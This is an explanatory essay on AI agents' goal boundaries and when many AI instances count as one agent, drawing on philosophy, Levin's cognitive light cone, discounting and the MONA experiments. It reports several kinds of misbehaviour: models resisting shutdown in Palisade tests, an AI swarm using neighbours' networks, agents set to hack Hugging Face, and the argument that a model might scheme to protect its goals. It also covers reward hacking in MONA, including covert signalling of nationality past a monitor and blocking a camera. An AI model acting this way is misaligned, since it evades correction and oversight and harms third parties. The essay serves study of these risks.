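# How Far an AI System's Goals Reach, and When Many AIs Count as One Agent

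## Goals, agents and the two questions

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, with little human supervision. Two questions about these programs have proved hard to answer. The first is how much space and time an agent's goals cover. The second is whether many copies of a program, or many different programs, that work together on a task are many agents or a single agent with its own goals. Biologists and philosophers were asking similar questions about cells, ant colonies and corporations well before anyone asked them about software.

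*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a scenario that raises both questions. In 2030, the owner of a slow home network taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed it up. The assistant, an imagined future version of Anthropic's Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network and others consult a service built on GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router and surveys nearby access points, and an Alexa device coordinates with the rest. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that a 60% improvement is possible. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the household has been piggybacking on other people's networks, including a defence contractor's.

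How many AI actors are in that story? Perhaps all the Claudes are one agent, since they began as identical copies. Or perhaps there are eighteen agents, each with its own task and memory, and the Qwens are either further agents or more like limbs. What was their goal? It could have been a faster connection in one house on one Saturday, or a fast connection there for as long as the new settings lasted, with the neighbours' networks mattering only as a means. The scene is fictional but not far-fetched. Arbel and colleagues point out that the developer of the Kimi K2.5 model already advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents.

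### Models, instances, agents

"Claude" stands for several things in this story, which is part of the trouble. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a *model* in its glossary as a computer program, often produced by automatic learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the text it is working from) and its own memory. So the story has one Claude model and eighteen Claude instances. An instance is not a physical object either, since a single conversation can move between many chips in different parts of the world.

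Developers turn a model into an agent by adding what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaffolding: tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, plus the code that connects them to the model. The user then usually states a goal in ordinary language. Several AI agents that act in a shared setting and affect one another form a *multi-agent system*, which may or may not be an agent itself.

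There is little agreement on what "agent" means. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list seven definitions from computer science that vary considerably in what they include. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors, including a thermostat. Shavit and colleagues (2023) reserve "agentic" for systems whose actions keep contributing to goals over an extended period without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance, which excludes a thermostat. Even the strict definitions require less than philosophers require of human beings, as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for instance, do not require a robot that crosses a room to have beliefs like a person's.

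Definitions that are neither very strict nor very loose suit both questions. An *agent* is a system whose behaviour is well explained by saying that it chooses actions for their effects. A *goal* is a condition of the world that a system works to bring about or keep, and restores when something disturbs it. For example, if someone opens a window in January, a thermostat set to 20 °C runs the boiler until the room is back at that temperature. Being "well explained" in this way is a matter of degree, and thermostats are near the bottom of the scale.

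A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. The thermostat's policy is to turn the boiler on below 20 °C. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses a more general definition, in which the rule may draw on everything the agent has seen and done so far and may be partly random. A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

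Suppose a manufacturer hands its purchasing to an AI agent, and the factory needs 400 bearings by Friday. Supplier A charges £2.00 apiece and delivers on time in 95% of cases. Supplier B charges £1.60 and manages 80%. Let the utility of an outcome be minus the pounds spent, minus a further 3,000 if the bearings come late and the production line stops. Then:

- buying from A has an expected utility of −800 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −950
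- buying from B has an expected utility of −640 − 0.20 × 3,000 = −1,240

so the agent buys from A. If the penalty for a stopped line is only 1,000, the figures become −850 and −840 and the agent buys from B. The switch comes at a penalty of about 1,067, which means that somebody who sees only this one purchase learns on which side of 1,067 the penalty lies and nothing finer than that.

The classical defence of describing a real system's behaviour with a utility function is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine restates. If an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, does not abruptly reverse a preference when probabilities change very slightly, and keeps its preference between two gambles when the same third gamble is mixed into both, then it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Only the function's scale and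 zero point are arbitrary, so the agent would buy the same bearings if every number above were doubled and increased by 50. The theorem does not show that any such numbers exist inside the machine, and exact maximisation would take far more computation than any real agent has.

### The intentional stance

Most of the tests for goals in AI systems build on an idea from philosophy, that a system can be described by what it acts as if it wanted. Daniel Dennett (1971) introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* with the example of an opponent trying to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. The opponent could take the *physical stance* and trace the electrical states of the computer's circuits, but this is hopeless in practice, though possible in principle. The opponent could also take the *design stance* and follow the instructions in a copy of the program by hand, but by 1971 the best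 chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. That leaves the *intentional stance*, which is to assume that the computer is trying to win, has the position of the pieces right, and will pick the best move available.

Ten years later he described the general method. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. The prediction is that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Someone who assumes that the router swarm wants bandwidth can predict, without knowing anything about what is happening on the chips, that it will try an open access point next door.

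An obvious objection is that the recipe works on anything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, raises this objection himself with the example of a lectern. Perhaps it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, so we would correctly predict that it will not move. He replies that this story gives us no prediction we did not already have. The same is true of a rock on a hillside. If we carry it back up, it rolls down again, so in a sense it returns to a condition when disturbed, but we could already predict that from gravity and the slope. Ascribing a goal is justified only if it lets us predict something we could not otherwise predict with reasonable effort.

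That reply raises another worry, which Dennett credits to Robert Nozick. If the stance is a shortcut for observers of limited ability, then whether something has goals seems to depend on who is looking. If Martians could predict the stock market by tracking particles, would people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view? Dennett thinks the Martians would be missing a pattern. A broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors could have dialled with different finger movements, or another broker could have placed the order, and the market would have gone on in the same way. That pattern exists whether or not the Martians are interested in it. So anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is objective.

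This is a stronger position than the one he held in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategies for predicting it, and declined to say that such systems really have beliefs. One can use the part about success without settling that dispute, because success in prediction is measurable. However, the computer scientist John McCarthy held in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is unfair to demand a definition that would decide every conceivable case. Dennett himself allows that two rival interpretations of one person may be about equally good. Some swarms may therefore have no exact number of agents in them.

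The range of conditions in which the prediction holds also matters. Levine suggests wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner. When the room cools, the thermostat runs the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. "It is trying to keep the room at 20 °C" was an excellent prediction only until the wiring changed. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would need some model of what each mechanism does.

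### Four extents

When people say that an AI system is large, or global, or confined to a sandbox, they may mean any of four things: where the hardware sits, what the system can sense, what it can affect, and what its goals concern. A system's *reach* is the part of the world it can affect. Its *goal boundary* is the limit in space and time beyond which the state of the world makes no difference to how well the system meets its goal. (Michael Levin's "cognitive light cone" depicts how far out goals can lie.) All four differ from one another in a thermostat and in the purchasing agent from the bearings example.

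| | Hall thermostat | Company's purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A box on the wall | Servers in another country |
| Sensing | The air next to the box, at this moment | The stock database, price lists, e-mail |
| Reach | Every radiator on the circuit, the gas bill, the gases leaving the flue | Suppliers' order books, lorries, the bank balance, contracts that run for years |
| Goal | The temperature of the hall, now | Bearings on the shelves of two plants, and money spent, up to the end of the quarter |

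Reach is often by far the widest. The thermostat warms bedrooms and adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere that will outlast the house, but neither effect changes how well it does its job. The purchasing agent can sign a ten-year supply contract. If its goal covers only the current quarter, a contract that saves £5,000 by the end of the quarter and loses far more in year three counts as a good one. The harm would come from an agent with a *small* goal boundary and a long reach.

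A system's goal can also concern things outside its reach. In an August heatwave, the thermostat's goal still concerns the hall, but a boiler cannot cool it. The purchasing agent's target may include the stock at a sister plant for which someone else places the orders. What a system senses can also differ from what its goal concerns. If thieves empty the shelves overnight and leave the database untouched, the agent reads a count of 400 bearings and does nothing, but its goal has already failed if that goal concerns bearings and not database entries.

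A strike at a port 2,000 miles away might leave the shelves bare and so greatly affect how well the agent meets its goal. The port is still outside the goal boundary, because the strike matters only through its effect on the shelves and the bill. If those are held fixed, the outcome has the same utility whatever happens at the port. If the boundary included such indirect influences, nearly every goal would extend over nearly the whole world, since nearly everything has some influence on everything else.

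Dennett's thermostat example shows that the extents can grow independently. He starts with a bare thermostat, whose mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train just as well if someone connected it to them. He then adds an eye that recognises shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. By the end the device senses far more and its reach extends into the fuel market, but its purpose is still to keep one room warm.

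### Which parts to count

The goals we ascribe to a system depend on where we draw its boundary, which the discussion so far has taken as given. For example, a room might have a heater that runs below 19 °C and a cooler that runs above 23 °C. The heater's behaviour fits the goal of keeping the room no colder than 19 °C, and the cooler's fits the goal of keeping it no warmer than 23 °C. If we treat the two devices as one system, its behaviour fits the goal of keeping the room between 19 and 23 °C, which neither device has alone.

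If the settings are swapped, the heater runs below 23 and the cooler runs above 19. The room still stays between 19 and 23 if both machines are strong enough, but throughout that range they run against each other. The electricity bill would distinguish this pair from the first, though temperature readings alone would not. The bill is evidence against treating the second pair as one agent that wants a comfortable room, because such an agent would switch one of the machines off.

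Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence is general. They start from four conditions for agency: a boundary that separates the system from its surroundings, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to its inputs. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a prior choice by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity. A learning program built on a neural network has the same ambiguity. One can count all its layers and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers, and the optimal policy can change with the choice. The argument is philosophical, and they say that a formal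 proof is still to come.

A footnote in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective, not an objective feature of the system. The objection is strong if all frames are equally good. Abel and colleagues do call the choices arbitrary, but they also suggest selecting frames by how well they predict. If that works, it mostly answers the objection, because the observer would pick the boundary but could still test the resulting ascription of goals against what happens. There is still no procedure for finding good boundaries. In *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of small simulated creatures, the "agent" was just the set of nodes that the experimenters had picked out beforehand, which nobody has done in the router story. The paper acknowledges that a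 deeper account would need a way to determine which subset of a larger network is the agent.

How many agents we count also depends on their goals. Arbel and colleagues, who ask whom the law should deter, describe identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's misdeeds won't deter Betty, so we should count two agents. If each twin is happy as long as *either* of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to whatever Betty did, so we should count them as one agent for the purpose of deterrence.

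They apply the same reasoning to shutting down an AI. If all the instances of a model share a goal, ending one conversation barely hinders that goal because other instances carry on, but if each instance has a goal drawn from its own user's request, ending the conversation ends the agent. As evidence that some models extend concern to their copies, they cite tests by Palisade Research, in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a prompt that says "you will never run again" is also more dramatic in other ways.

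Whether a goal comes from inside or outside an agent can also depend on which AIs count as one agent. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Levine notes that another AI agent, not a human, gave them that goal. Each of the hundreds got the goal from outside, much as it would get a user's instruction, but if all of them and the agent that supplied the goal count as one agent, the goal came from within.

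## The cognitive light cone as a map of goals

The term "cognitive light cone" comes from developmental biology. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) proposed comparing a tick, a dog, a tissue, a robot and an alien by the size of the goals they can pursue, without first deciding which of them have minds. The name borrows from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything that light from the event could reach and everything from which light could have reached it.

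The drawing shows time vertically, with the present in the middle, the past below and the future above. The horizontal axis combines all three dimensions of space, measured outward from the system. The region extends as far down as the system remembers, as far up as it can anticipate, and as far to either side as it can measure and try to change things. It is usually a rough diamond, widest at the present, because memory and prediction both get less reliable with distance.

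A tick's region is little more than a dot, since a tick senses and acts only on what is next to it and has hardly any memory or foresight. A dog's region extends well into the past but only a little way into the future or outward in space. A human's goes back about 100 years and forward by decades, and for some people it covers the planet or more. Levin mentions people who worry about the fate of the Sun and work on long-distance space travel.

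The edge of the region is the most distant events that the system "can measure and attempts to regulate" in pursuing its goals. A goal in this sense, like a thermostat's, has a set point and a feedback loop and does not require self-awareness.

Levin also uses the drawing to define an individual: many parts make up one self when they work together toward a goal state. Pursuing a goal requires sensing, holding a set point and acting, and different parts may do each of these. In that case no part has the goal by itself, and the individual is the whole set of parts that completes the feedback loop. By this rule, the Claude instances, the Qwens and the Alexa device in the router story are one individual with respect to the goal of a faster connection. Each instance may also be an individual with a smaller task, because selves can nest. A cell, an organ, an animal and a swarm can each have a cone,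 and Levin sees no need to pick one level as the real one.

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, adds two further marks of a self. A self has memories that connect what happened to its different parts, and it is the thing that rewards and punishments act on. A swarm whose members lose their context when the job ends would do badly on the memory criterion.

The goals we ascribe depend on which parts we count, as the heater and cooler showed, but which parts we count also depends on the goal. To deal with this circularity, Levin proposes guessing the parts and the goal together, and keeping the guess if experiments show that it improves prediction and control.

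### Cells that keep up an organ, and cells that stop

The main evidence concerns cells. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes a single cell's goals as spanning microns and minutes, since the cell only keeps its own chemistry within limits. Cells that work together maintain much larger structures. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a limb from wherever it was cut and stops when the limb is complete. When experimenters rearranged the faces of tadpoles, the eyes and jaws moved along abnormal paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog face. The complete limb and the frog face count as goals because the tissue reaches them from many starting points. No single cell could have the length of a limb as one of its own goals.

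The coupling between cells is partly electrical. Every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and neighbouring cells pass charged particles to each other through channels called gap junctions. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of calcium, which surges inside an injured cell and spreads through the junctions to the cells around it. Calcium ions carry no information about which cell was injured, so each neighbour responds to the calcium as its own. This lets a cell respond to events far from its surface.

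On this account, a cancer cell has disconnected from the network. Its gap junctions close, it stops receiving signals from the rest of the body, and it multiplies and moves to wherever conditions are good, as its single-celled ancestors did. Levin describes this as a self that has shrunk in space from a body to one cell, and in time from the hundred years or so over which tissues can maintain a body to the year or less in which a tumour may kill its host and itself. He insists that the cancer cell is no more selfish than it was before, but looks after a smaller self.

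The claim about time is weaker than the claim about space. A thermostat that works for thirty years just corrects the current temperature over and over, so it doesn't have a thirty-year goal. A tissue that replaces worn cells for a century might be doing the same. Showing that a goal lies in the future requires a process that heads for a state it will not reach for some time, so regrowth is a better example than upkeep. Levin cites an experiment in which 24 hours of chemical treatment set off limb regrowth that continued for 11 months without further help, a long time for a cell but much less than a century.

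If the account is right, then cutting or restoring communication between cells should start or stop cancer without any change in their genes. Levin cites experiments on tadpoles that did both:

- Researchers *depolarised* one population of cells in genetically normal tadpoles, meaning that they reduced the voltage across the membranes. Normal pigment cells then became metastatic, the state in which cancer cells spread through the body.
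- Researchers gave tadpoles human oncogenes, which normally cause tumours, and *hyperpolarised* cells, meaning that they increased the voltage (in some cases with light-controlled channels). This prevented the tumours.

Older work points the same way. Sheets of plastic between cells induce tumours, whereas the same plastic in powdered form does not.

These results make it hard to believe that cancer comes only from damaged genes in single cells, but they don't show that any agent's goals shrank. The experimenters changed a voltage and watched what the cells did. A biologist who sees voltage as one more signal controlling cell division could have made the same prediction.

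Another of Levin's findings bears on whether many cells count as one agent. When something pushes a frog's pigment cells toward melanoma, some frogs develop it and others do not, but within each frog either all the pigment cells change or none do. Levin interprets this as one decision by one unit. A shared trigger affecting all the cells would explain the result just as well.

The philosopher Johannes Jaeger has attacked the biology more directly. His main complaint, according to *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024), is that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. The paper itself supports testing Levin's thesis further. If Jaeger is right, his criticism weakens the theory of cancer more than it weakens the drawing, because Levin allows that other kinds of signal could do the coupling.

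### A second cone

The 2019 boundary conflates what a system senses, what it can affect and what its goals are. The wording also shifts between trying to affect events and being able to. The lower half of the diagram is a further problem because it covers the past, which nobody can regulate. The line therefore marks memory below the present and something closer to goals above it.

By March 2022 Levin had said explicitly that the distances represent the size of a system's goals, not how far it can sense. Two months later Doctor and colleagues, including Levin, drew two cones. The *physical light cone* contains the states the agent could reach from the present under the laws of physics. The *care light cone* contains the states that matter to the agent, whether or not it can reach them.

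So the care cone is close to a goal boundary, and the physical cone is close to reach. Year three of the purchasing agent's supply contract falls only inside the physical cone. If the agent's target includes stock at the sister plant that it can neither see nor supply, that stock falls only inside the care cone. It is outside the 2019 boundary because that boundary required measurement.

A care cone need not look like a cone. Doctor and colleagues sketch a "futurist", a "historian" and a "chauvinist", whose regions have different shapes and may break up into separate clouds. For example, someone might care about a house in Lagos and a grave in Leeds but nothing in between.

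Doctor and colleagues first tie care to what an agent spends energy on in spite of disturbances. They then discuss the Bodhisattva vow, in which a Buddhist promises to seek awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings throughout space and time. They argue that the commitment by itself makes the care cone infinite, but concede that someone who takes the vow will in many ways carry on as before. This is hard to reconcile with their first account, because if care is energy spent, the vow enlarges the cone only as far as the person's later conduct does. Counting the promise alone as care would avoid the conflict, but then a person could have an infinite cone without any further effort, and we could infer little about their behaviour from it.

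Their chess example is inconsistent in a similar way. Each point in the diagram is a board position, and the physical cone holds the positions that legal moves can still lead to. The care cone holds positions with a checkmate, including mates that need rooks or a queen the player has already lost. This fits the definitions, but they also say that positions too many moves ahead for the player to read lie beyond her care, and that a perfect player's care would cover every possible board. A beginner who can see only three moves ahead still wants to win on move forty, so her goal reaches further than her calculation.

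### Drawing one for a language-model agent

Suppose a charity asks a language-model agent to keep its website running until 31 December. The agent has a tool that reports on two servers, a file of notes that goes back to March, and £50 a month to spend. The width and top of the agent's cone seem easy to draw, because the goal covers one website and runs until the end of the year.

The bottom of the cone, which shows how far back memory reaches, is harder to draw. Agents of this kind can keep records of their own. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents in a simulated town called Smallville that decide how to behave by observing, reflecting and planning. The agent's notes since March are memory in that sense. The text the model learned from covers thousands of years, and the agent can recount the fall of Rome, but none of it happened to the agent. If book knowledge counted, a human's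 memory would also go back much further than the 100 years in Levin's drawing. For a fair comparison, the agent's cone should therefore reach back only to March.

The same problem comes up on the future side. If someone asks the charity's agent about the death of the Sun, it will write two competent pages about events some five billion years away. On Levin's (2022) wording, this doesn't extend the agent's cone, because a system must be able to both represent a goal *and* work toward it, and a description meets only the first condition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook chapter, gives reasons to insist on the second condition. It treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence and discusses a gap between what models know and what they do. If a promise were enough, the agent would have an infinite cone as soon as it wrote that it would help all beings forever.

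Effort is a better test, and it is easier to see when an agent meets an obstacle. Suppose a disk will fill up on 20 November, the site's security certificate expires on 4 January, and its domain name lapses in three years. An agent whose goal stops at 31 December has a reason to clear the disk, but no reason to renew the certificate or the domain name. If it spends part of its £50 on the certificate, its goal may extend further than the instruction did. But it may just renew certificates routinely, so a tester would block the usual way of renewing and see whether the agent looks for another. An agent that lets the disk fill up may still have a goal that covers November, but have missed the warning or not known what to do. Methods for inferring goals from behaviour have to distinguish these cases.

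Even a perfect version of this test finds only the edge of the agent's current goal, while Levin's cone marks the largest goal the agent could have. The difference hardly matters for a tick, but it is large for a language-model agent, because one new sentence of instructions can replace a job that ends in December with one that ends in 2040, or one that ends today. The agent's cone in Levin's sense is then about as large as the largest job it could complete with its memory, tools and budget. Two instances of one model with the same equipment would have the same cone even while working on unrelated tasks. Whether a particular server lies inside an agent's present goal therefore depends on the region that goal covers, not on the whole cone.

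Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives a reason not to draw either one. He argues that living things can set intrinsic goals because they manufacture themselves, and that algorithms cannot. On that view, the December deadline belongs to the charity. Levin had responded to arguments of this kind a year earlier by asking where the line falls. He asked whether fish, single cells or mitochondria really care about anything, and how many living cells a robot would need before it cared.

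That reply does not settle the dispute, since a vague line can still separate clear cases. But the dispute is about whose goal it is, and we can map a goal without deciding that. A thermostat gets its set point from a person, and we can still say which room the goal concerns. Doctor and colleagues also concede something to Jaeger's side by suggesting that, where an AI depends on people to keep it going, one may want to treat the AI and its maintainers together as the system.

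### What anyone has measured

Levin calls his scheme "semi-quantitative", but its care side is less quantitative than that suggests. For example, a caption in the 2019 paper puts events several miles away or two weeks ahead beyond a dog's concern, while the text of the same paper mentions the adjacent town and next month, and Doctor and colleagues write of 100 miles and two months. These statements are compatible, because all of these events could lie beyond a dog's concern, but none of them comes with an experiment on dogs. Levin lists filling in the diagrams with behavioural data from animals and AI agents as future work, and grants that it is hard to find out what a system's goals are.

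The physical side is easier to compute. *Fractal AI* (2018) defines a *causal cone* as the set of all paths that a system can take from a given starting state within a given time. In a game, these paths can be counted. Chess allows 20 opening moves by White, 400 sequences after Black replies, 8,902 after White's second move and 197,281 after Black's second. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) points out that an agent spread over space cannot respond as a whole faster than signals can cross it. Levin's "maximum cognitive rate" is a similar quantity. If a swarm has members on opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 km apart over the surface, light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel between them. These numbers are exact, or nearly so, but they don't show which outcomes an agent prefers.

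Later work has done more to broaden the concept than to measure it. Pezzulo and Levin now describe the cone as having many dimensions, including memory, spatial range, the variety of means available to the agent and the range of others that it takes into account. An agent may have a large range on one dimension and a small range on another. A honey bee, for instance, may navigate over a wide area but look only a short time ahead. This description is more realistic, but it loses the simple ranking that made the drawing attractive, because a cone that is wider but shorter than another is neither larger nor smaller overall. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis Ciure and Levin, 2025) proposes a measure of how efficiently a system searches a space of possible solutions, but this does not measure how far the system's goals reach, since a chess program could score very well and have no goal beyond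 the board.

Seifert (2024) argues for combining Levin's account of goals with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. That would at least help with the upper half of the vertical axis, because reinforcement learning already has a number for how much less later rewards count.

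## How far into the future a goal reaches

That number is the *discount factor*, which lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay. It is one of several formal ways to put a time limit on a goal.

The simplest limit on how far into the future a goal reaches is a deadline. The charity's agent has to keep a website running until 31 December, so its utility function depends only on the state of the site up to midnight that day. Two goals with the same deadline can still differ in which moments count. An agent that leaves the site down until the 30th can still meet the goal of having it running *by* 31 December, but it has already failed to keep it running *until* then.

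Training introduces another limit. In reinforcement learning, developers usually divide practice into *episodes*, such as one game or one coding job, and training counts only the rewards that arrive before the episode ends. The trained model need not contain anything that corresponds to this limit.

Discounting weakens later rewards gradually. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe ordinary reinforcement learning as a search for the policy with the highest expected sum of present and discounted future rewards. Writing γ for the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards at successive steps, that sum is

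r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away is worth 50% of its immediate value, one 100 steps away 37%, and one 300 steps away 5%. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the same as 100 steps without discounting, so people call 100 steps the *effective horizon*. The arithmetic is the same for an agent that doesn't discount but faces a 1% chance after each step that everything stops.

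To convert a discount factor into a length of time, we need to know how long each step takes. A hundred steps is 100 seconds if the agent acts once a second and 100 days if it acts once a day. An agent that acts every second needs a discount factor of about 0.99999988 to look 100 days ahead. A language-model agent's step is often one use of a tool, so 100 steps might take five minutes, or more than three months if each one starts an overnight job.

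A discount factor of 0.99 does not set a strict goal boundary. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004% of its value, but a reward of 25,000 at that distance still outweighs a reward of 1 now. If the designer caps the reward at each step at 1, everything from step 459 onward adds less than 1 to a possible total of 100. A designer willing to ignore that last 1% can draw the boundary there.

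Goals can also be defined without rewards. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal as a set of wanted states and a *temporal operator*, which specifies when the world must be in one of them: Now, Next (one step later) or Eventually (at any later time). Goals can be linked in a chain or be alternatives to each other. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine by a set sequence of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

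A goal's depth does not measure how much time it spans. "Eventually the site is back up" has depth 1 and no deadline, while a repair in twelve movements has depth 12 and may be over in a minute.

### Short plans and long runs

How long a system runs is a poor guide to how far its goal reaches. Many control programs plan a fixed distance ahead, carry out the first step, and then plan again from the new state. Engineers call this *receding-horizon planning*. A heating controller that replans every hour may run for twenty years without ever planning more than 24 hours ahead.

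Suppose such a controller looks seven days ahead and can order a new filter, which costs £10 today and saves £1 a day for a year. Over seven days the filter would lose £3, so the controller doesn't order it. The calculation gives the same result every day, and by the end of the year the household is £355 worse off than it could have been. A controller that looked 30 days ahead would have ordered the filter on the first day.

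However, some planners also estimate how well things will go after the window ends. Chess programs, for example, search a number of moves ahead and then score the position they have reached. Because the score is an estimate of how the rest of the game will go, a program may give up a pawn for an attack that ends beyond the moves it has searched. The length of such a planner's plan is therefore a poor guide to how far into the future its goal reaches.

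A goal can also outlast the instance that pursues it. Say the charity starts a new instance every morning and shuts it down at night. Before shutdown, each instance writes in the notes that the disk is filling up and that the site must stay online until 31 December, and the next one reads this and carries on. The goal then lasts for months even though no instance lasts a day, whether or not we count the succession of instances as one agent.

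### What long goals require an agent to know

An agent that can achieve deep goals must have learned how its world works, according to a theorem by Richens and colleagues. The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two available actions, and fixed probabilities for what follows an action. The agent must see the full state and not choose at random. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

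Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that one can work out an estimate of p from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.75 at depth 2, which is useless, but it falls to 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depths up to 501 must have the probability right to within 0.1.

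The proof offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Imagine a robot pushing a door that sometimes sticks. Its goal is to push the door 100 times and correctly predict beforehand whether it will open at most 30 times or more than 30 times. We then repeat the offer with other numbers in place of 30. If a competent robot switches from predicting "more than" to predicting "at most" when the number reaches around 40, we can infer that the door opens on about 40% of pushes and that the robot's policy contained this information.

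By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next state, nobody can extract any useful bound on the probabilities from its policy, even if the agent is perfect. To pick the better of two buttons, such an agent only has to know which is more likely to light the lamp, not how likely either is.

They also tested the method in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's competence condition. The average error of the extracted model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

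There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this theorem to the charity's agent. First, the agent sees only reports about two servers, and the proof doesn't cover partial views of the world. Second, the theorem concerns the goals an agent *could* achieve if somebody set them, which is closer to Levin's cone than to the boundary of the goal it has today. An agent can have a good model of next year without having any goal that extends past this afternoon.

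### Training on short episodes

The obvious way to get an agent that doesn't care about next year is *myopic training*, which credits each action only with its immediate or very near-term results. The extreme case is a discount factor of 0. Myopic training limits what is rewarded, but it doesn't directly limit what the trained model aims at.

Farquhar and colleagues point to language models as an example. Developers train them to predict the next token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. The people who wrote the training text were working toward a point, and a model has to pick up on that to predict the text well.

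The worry about agents is that they may have *beyond-episode goals*, which concern what happens after the episode ends. One reason not to expect such goals, given in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), is that training punishes them whenever they lead a model to give up reward within the episode for something later.

The weak point is the word "whenever". Suppose an episode lasts one day, and one candidate policy has the goal of keeping the website running today, while another has the goal of keeping it running indefinitely. On most days both clear the disk, restart the server and earn the same reward. Training can distinguish them only on a day when the two goals conflict, such as when spending today's budget on next year's security certificate is an option. If no such day occurs in training, neither policy is ruled out, and which one the developers get depends on which is easier to learn.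 Carlsmith describes this possibility, in which a model's long-term goal happens to correlate with reward closely enough that training doesn't correct it.

He also considers the possibility that a model with a long-term goal, understanding that it is in training, could earn high reward on purpose to avoid having that goal changed. Training might even push a model toward having a long-term goal, since the goal would give it a reason to earn high reward. The argument requires a model that knows a good deal about its own situation. It is a conceptual argument that shows how short episodes could produce long-term goals, but not how often they do.

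### Leaving the future to an overseer

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use short-sighted training to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*. In this kind of reward hacking, an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy whose steps succeed only together, such as weakening a test and then passing it. If training never credits the preparatory step with later reward, the agent gains nothing by taking that step.

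*Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) gives each action its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand. Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both.

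In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. Agents trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better code.

In the loan setting, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to covertly signal nationality through its tone, describing identical finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained agent's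 performance collapsed, while MONA's did not change.

One experiment used a small grid puzzle to vary the agent's horizon, meaning how many steps ahead it optimised. The puzzle has two boxes, and the agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score with both. With accurate approval scores, the agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box as intended, and agents that optimised further ahead learned to block the camera. With noisy scores, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but there was often a range of horizons in which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

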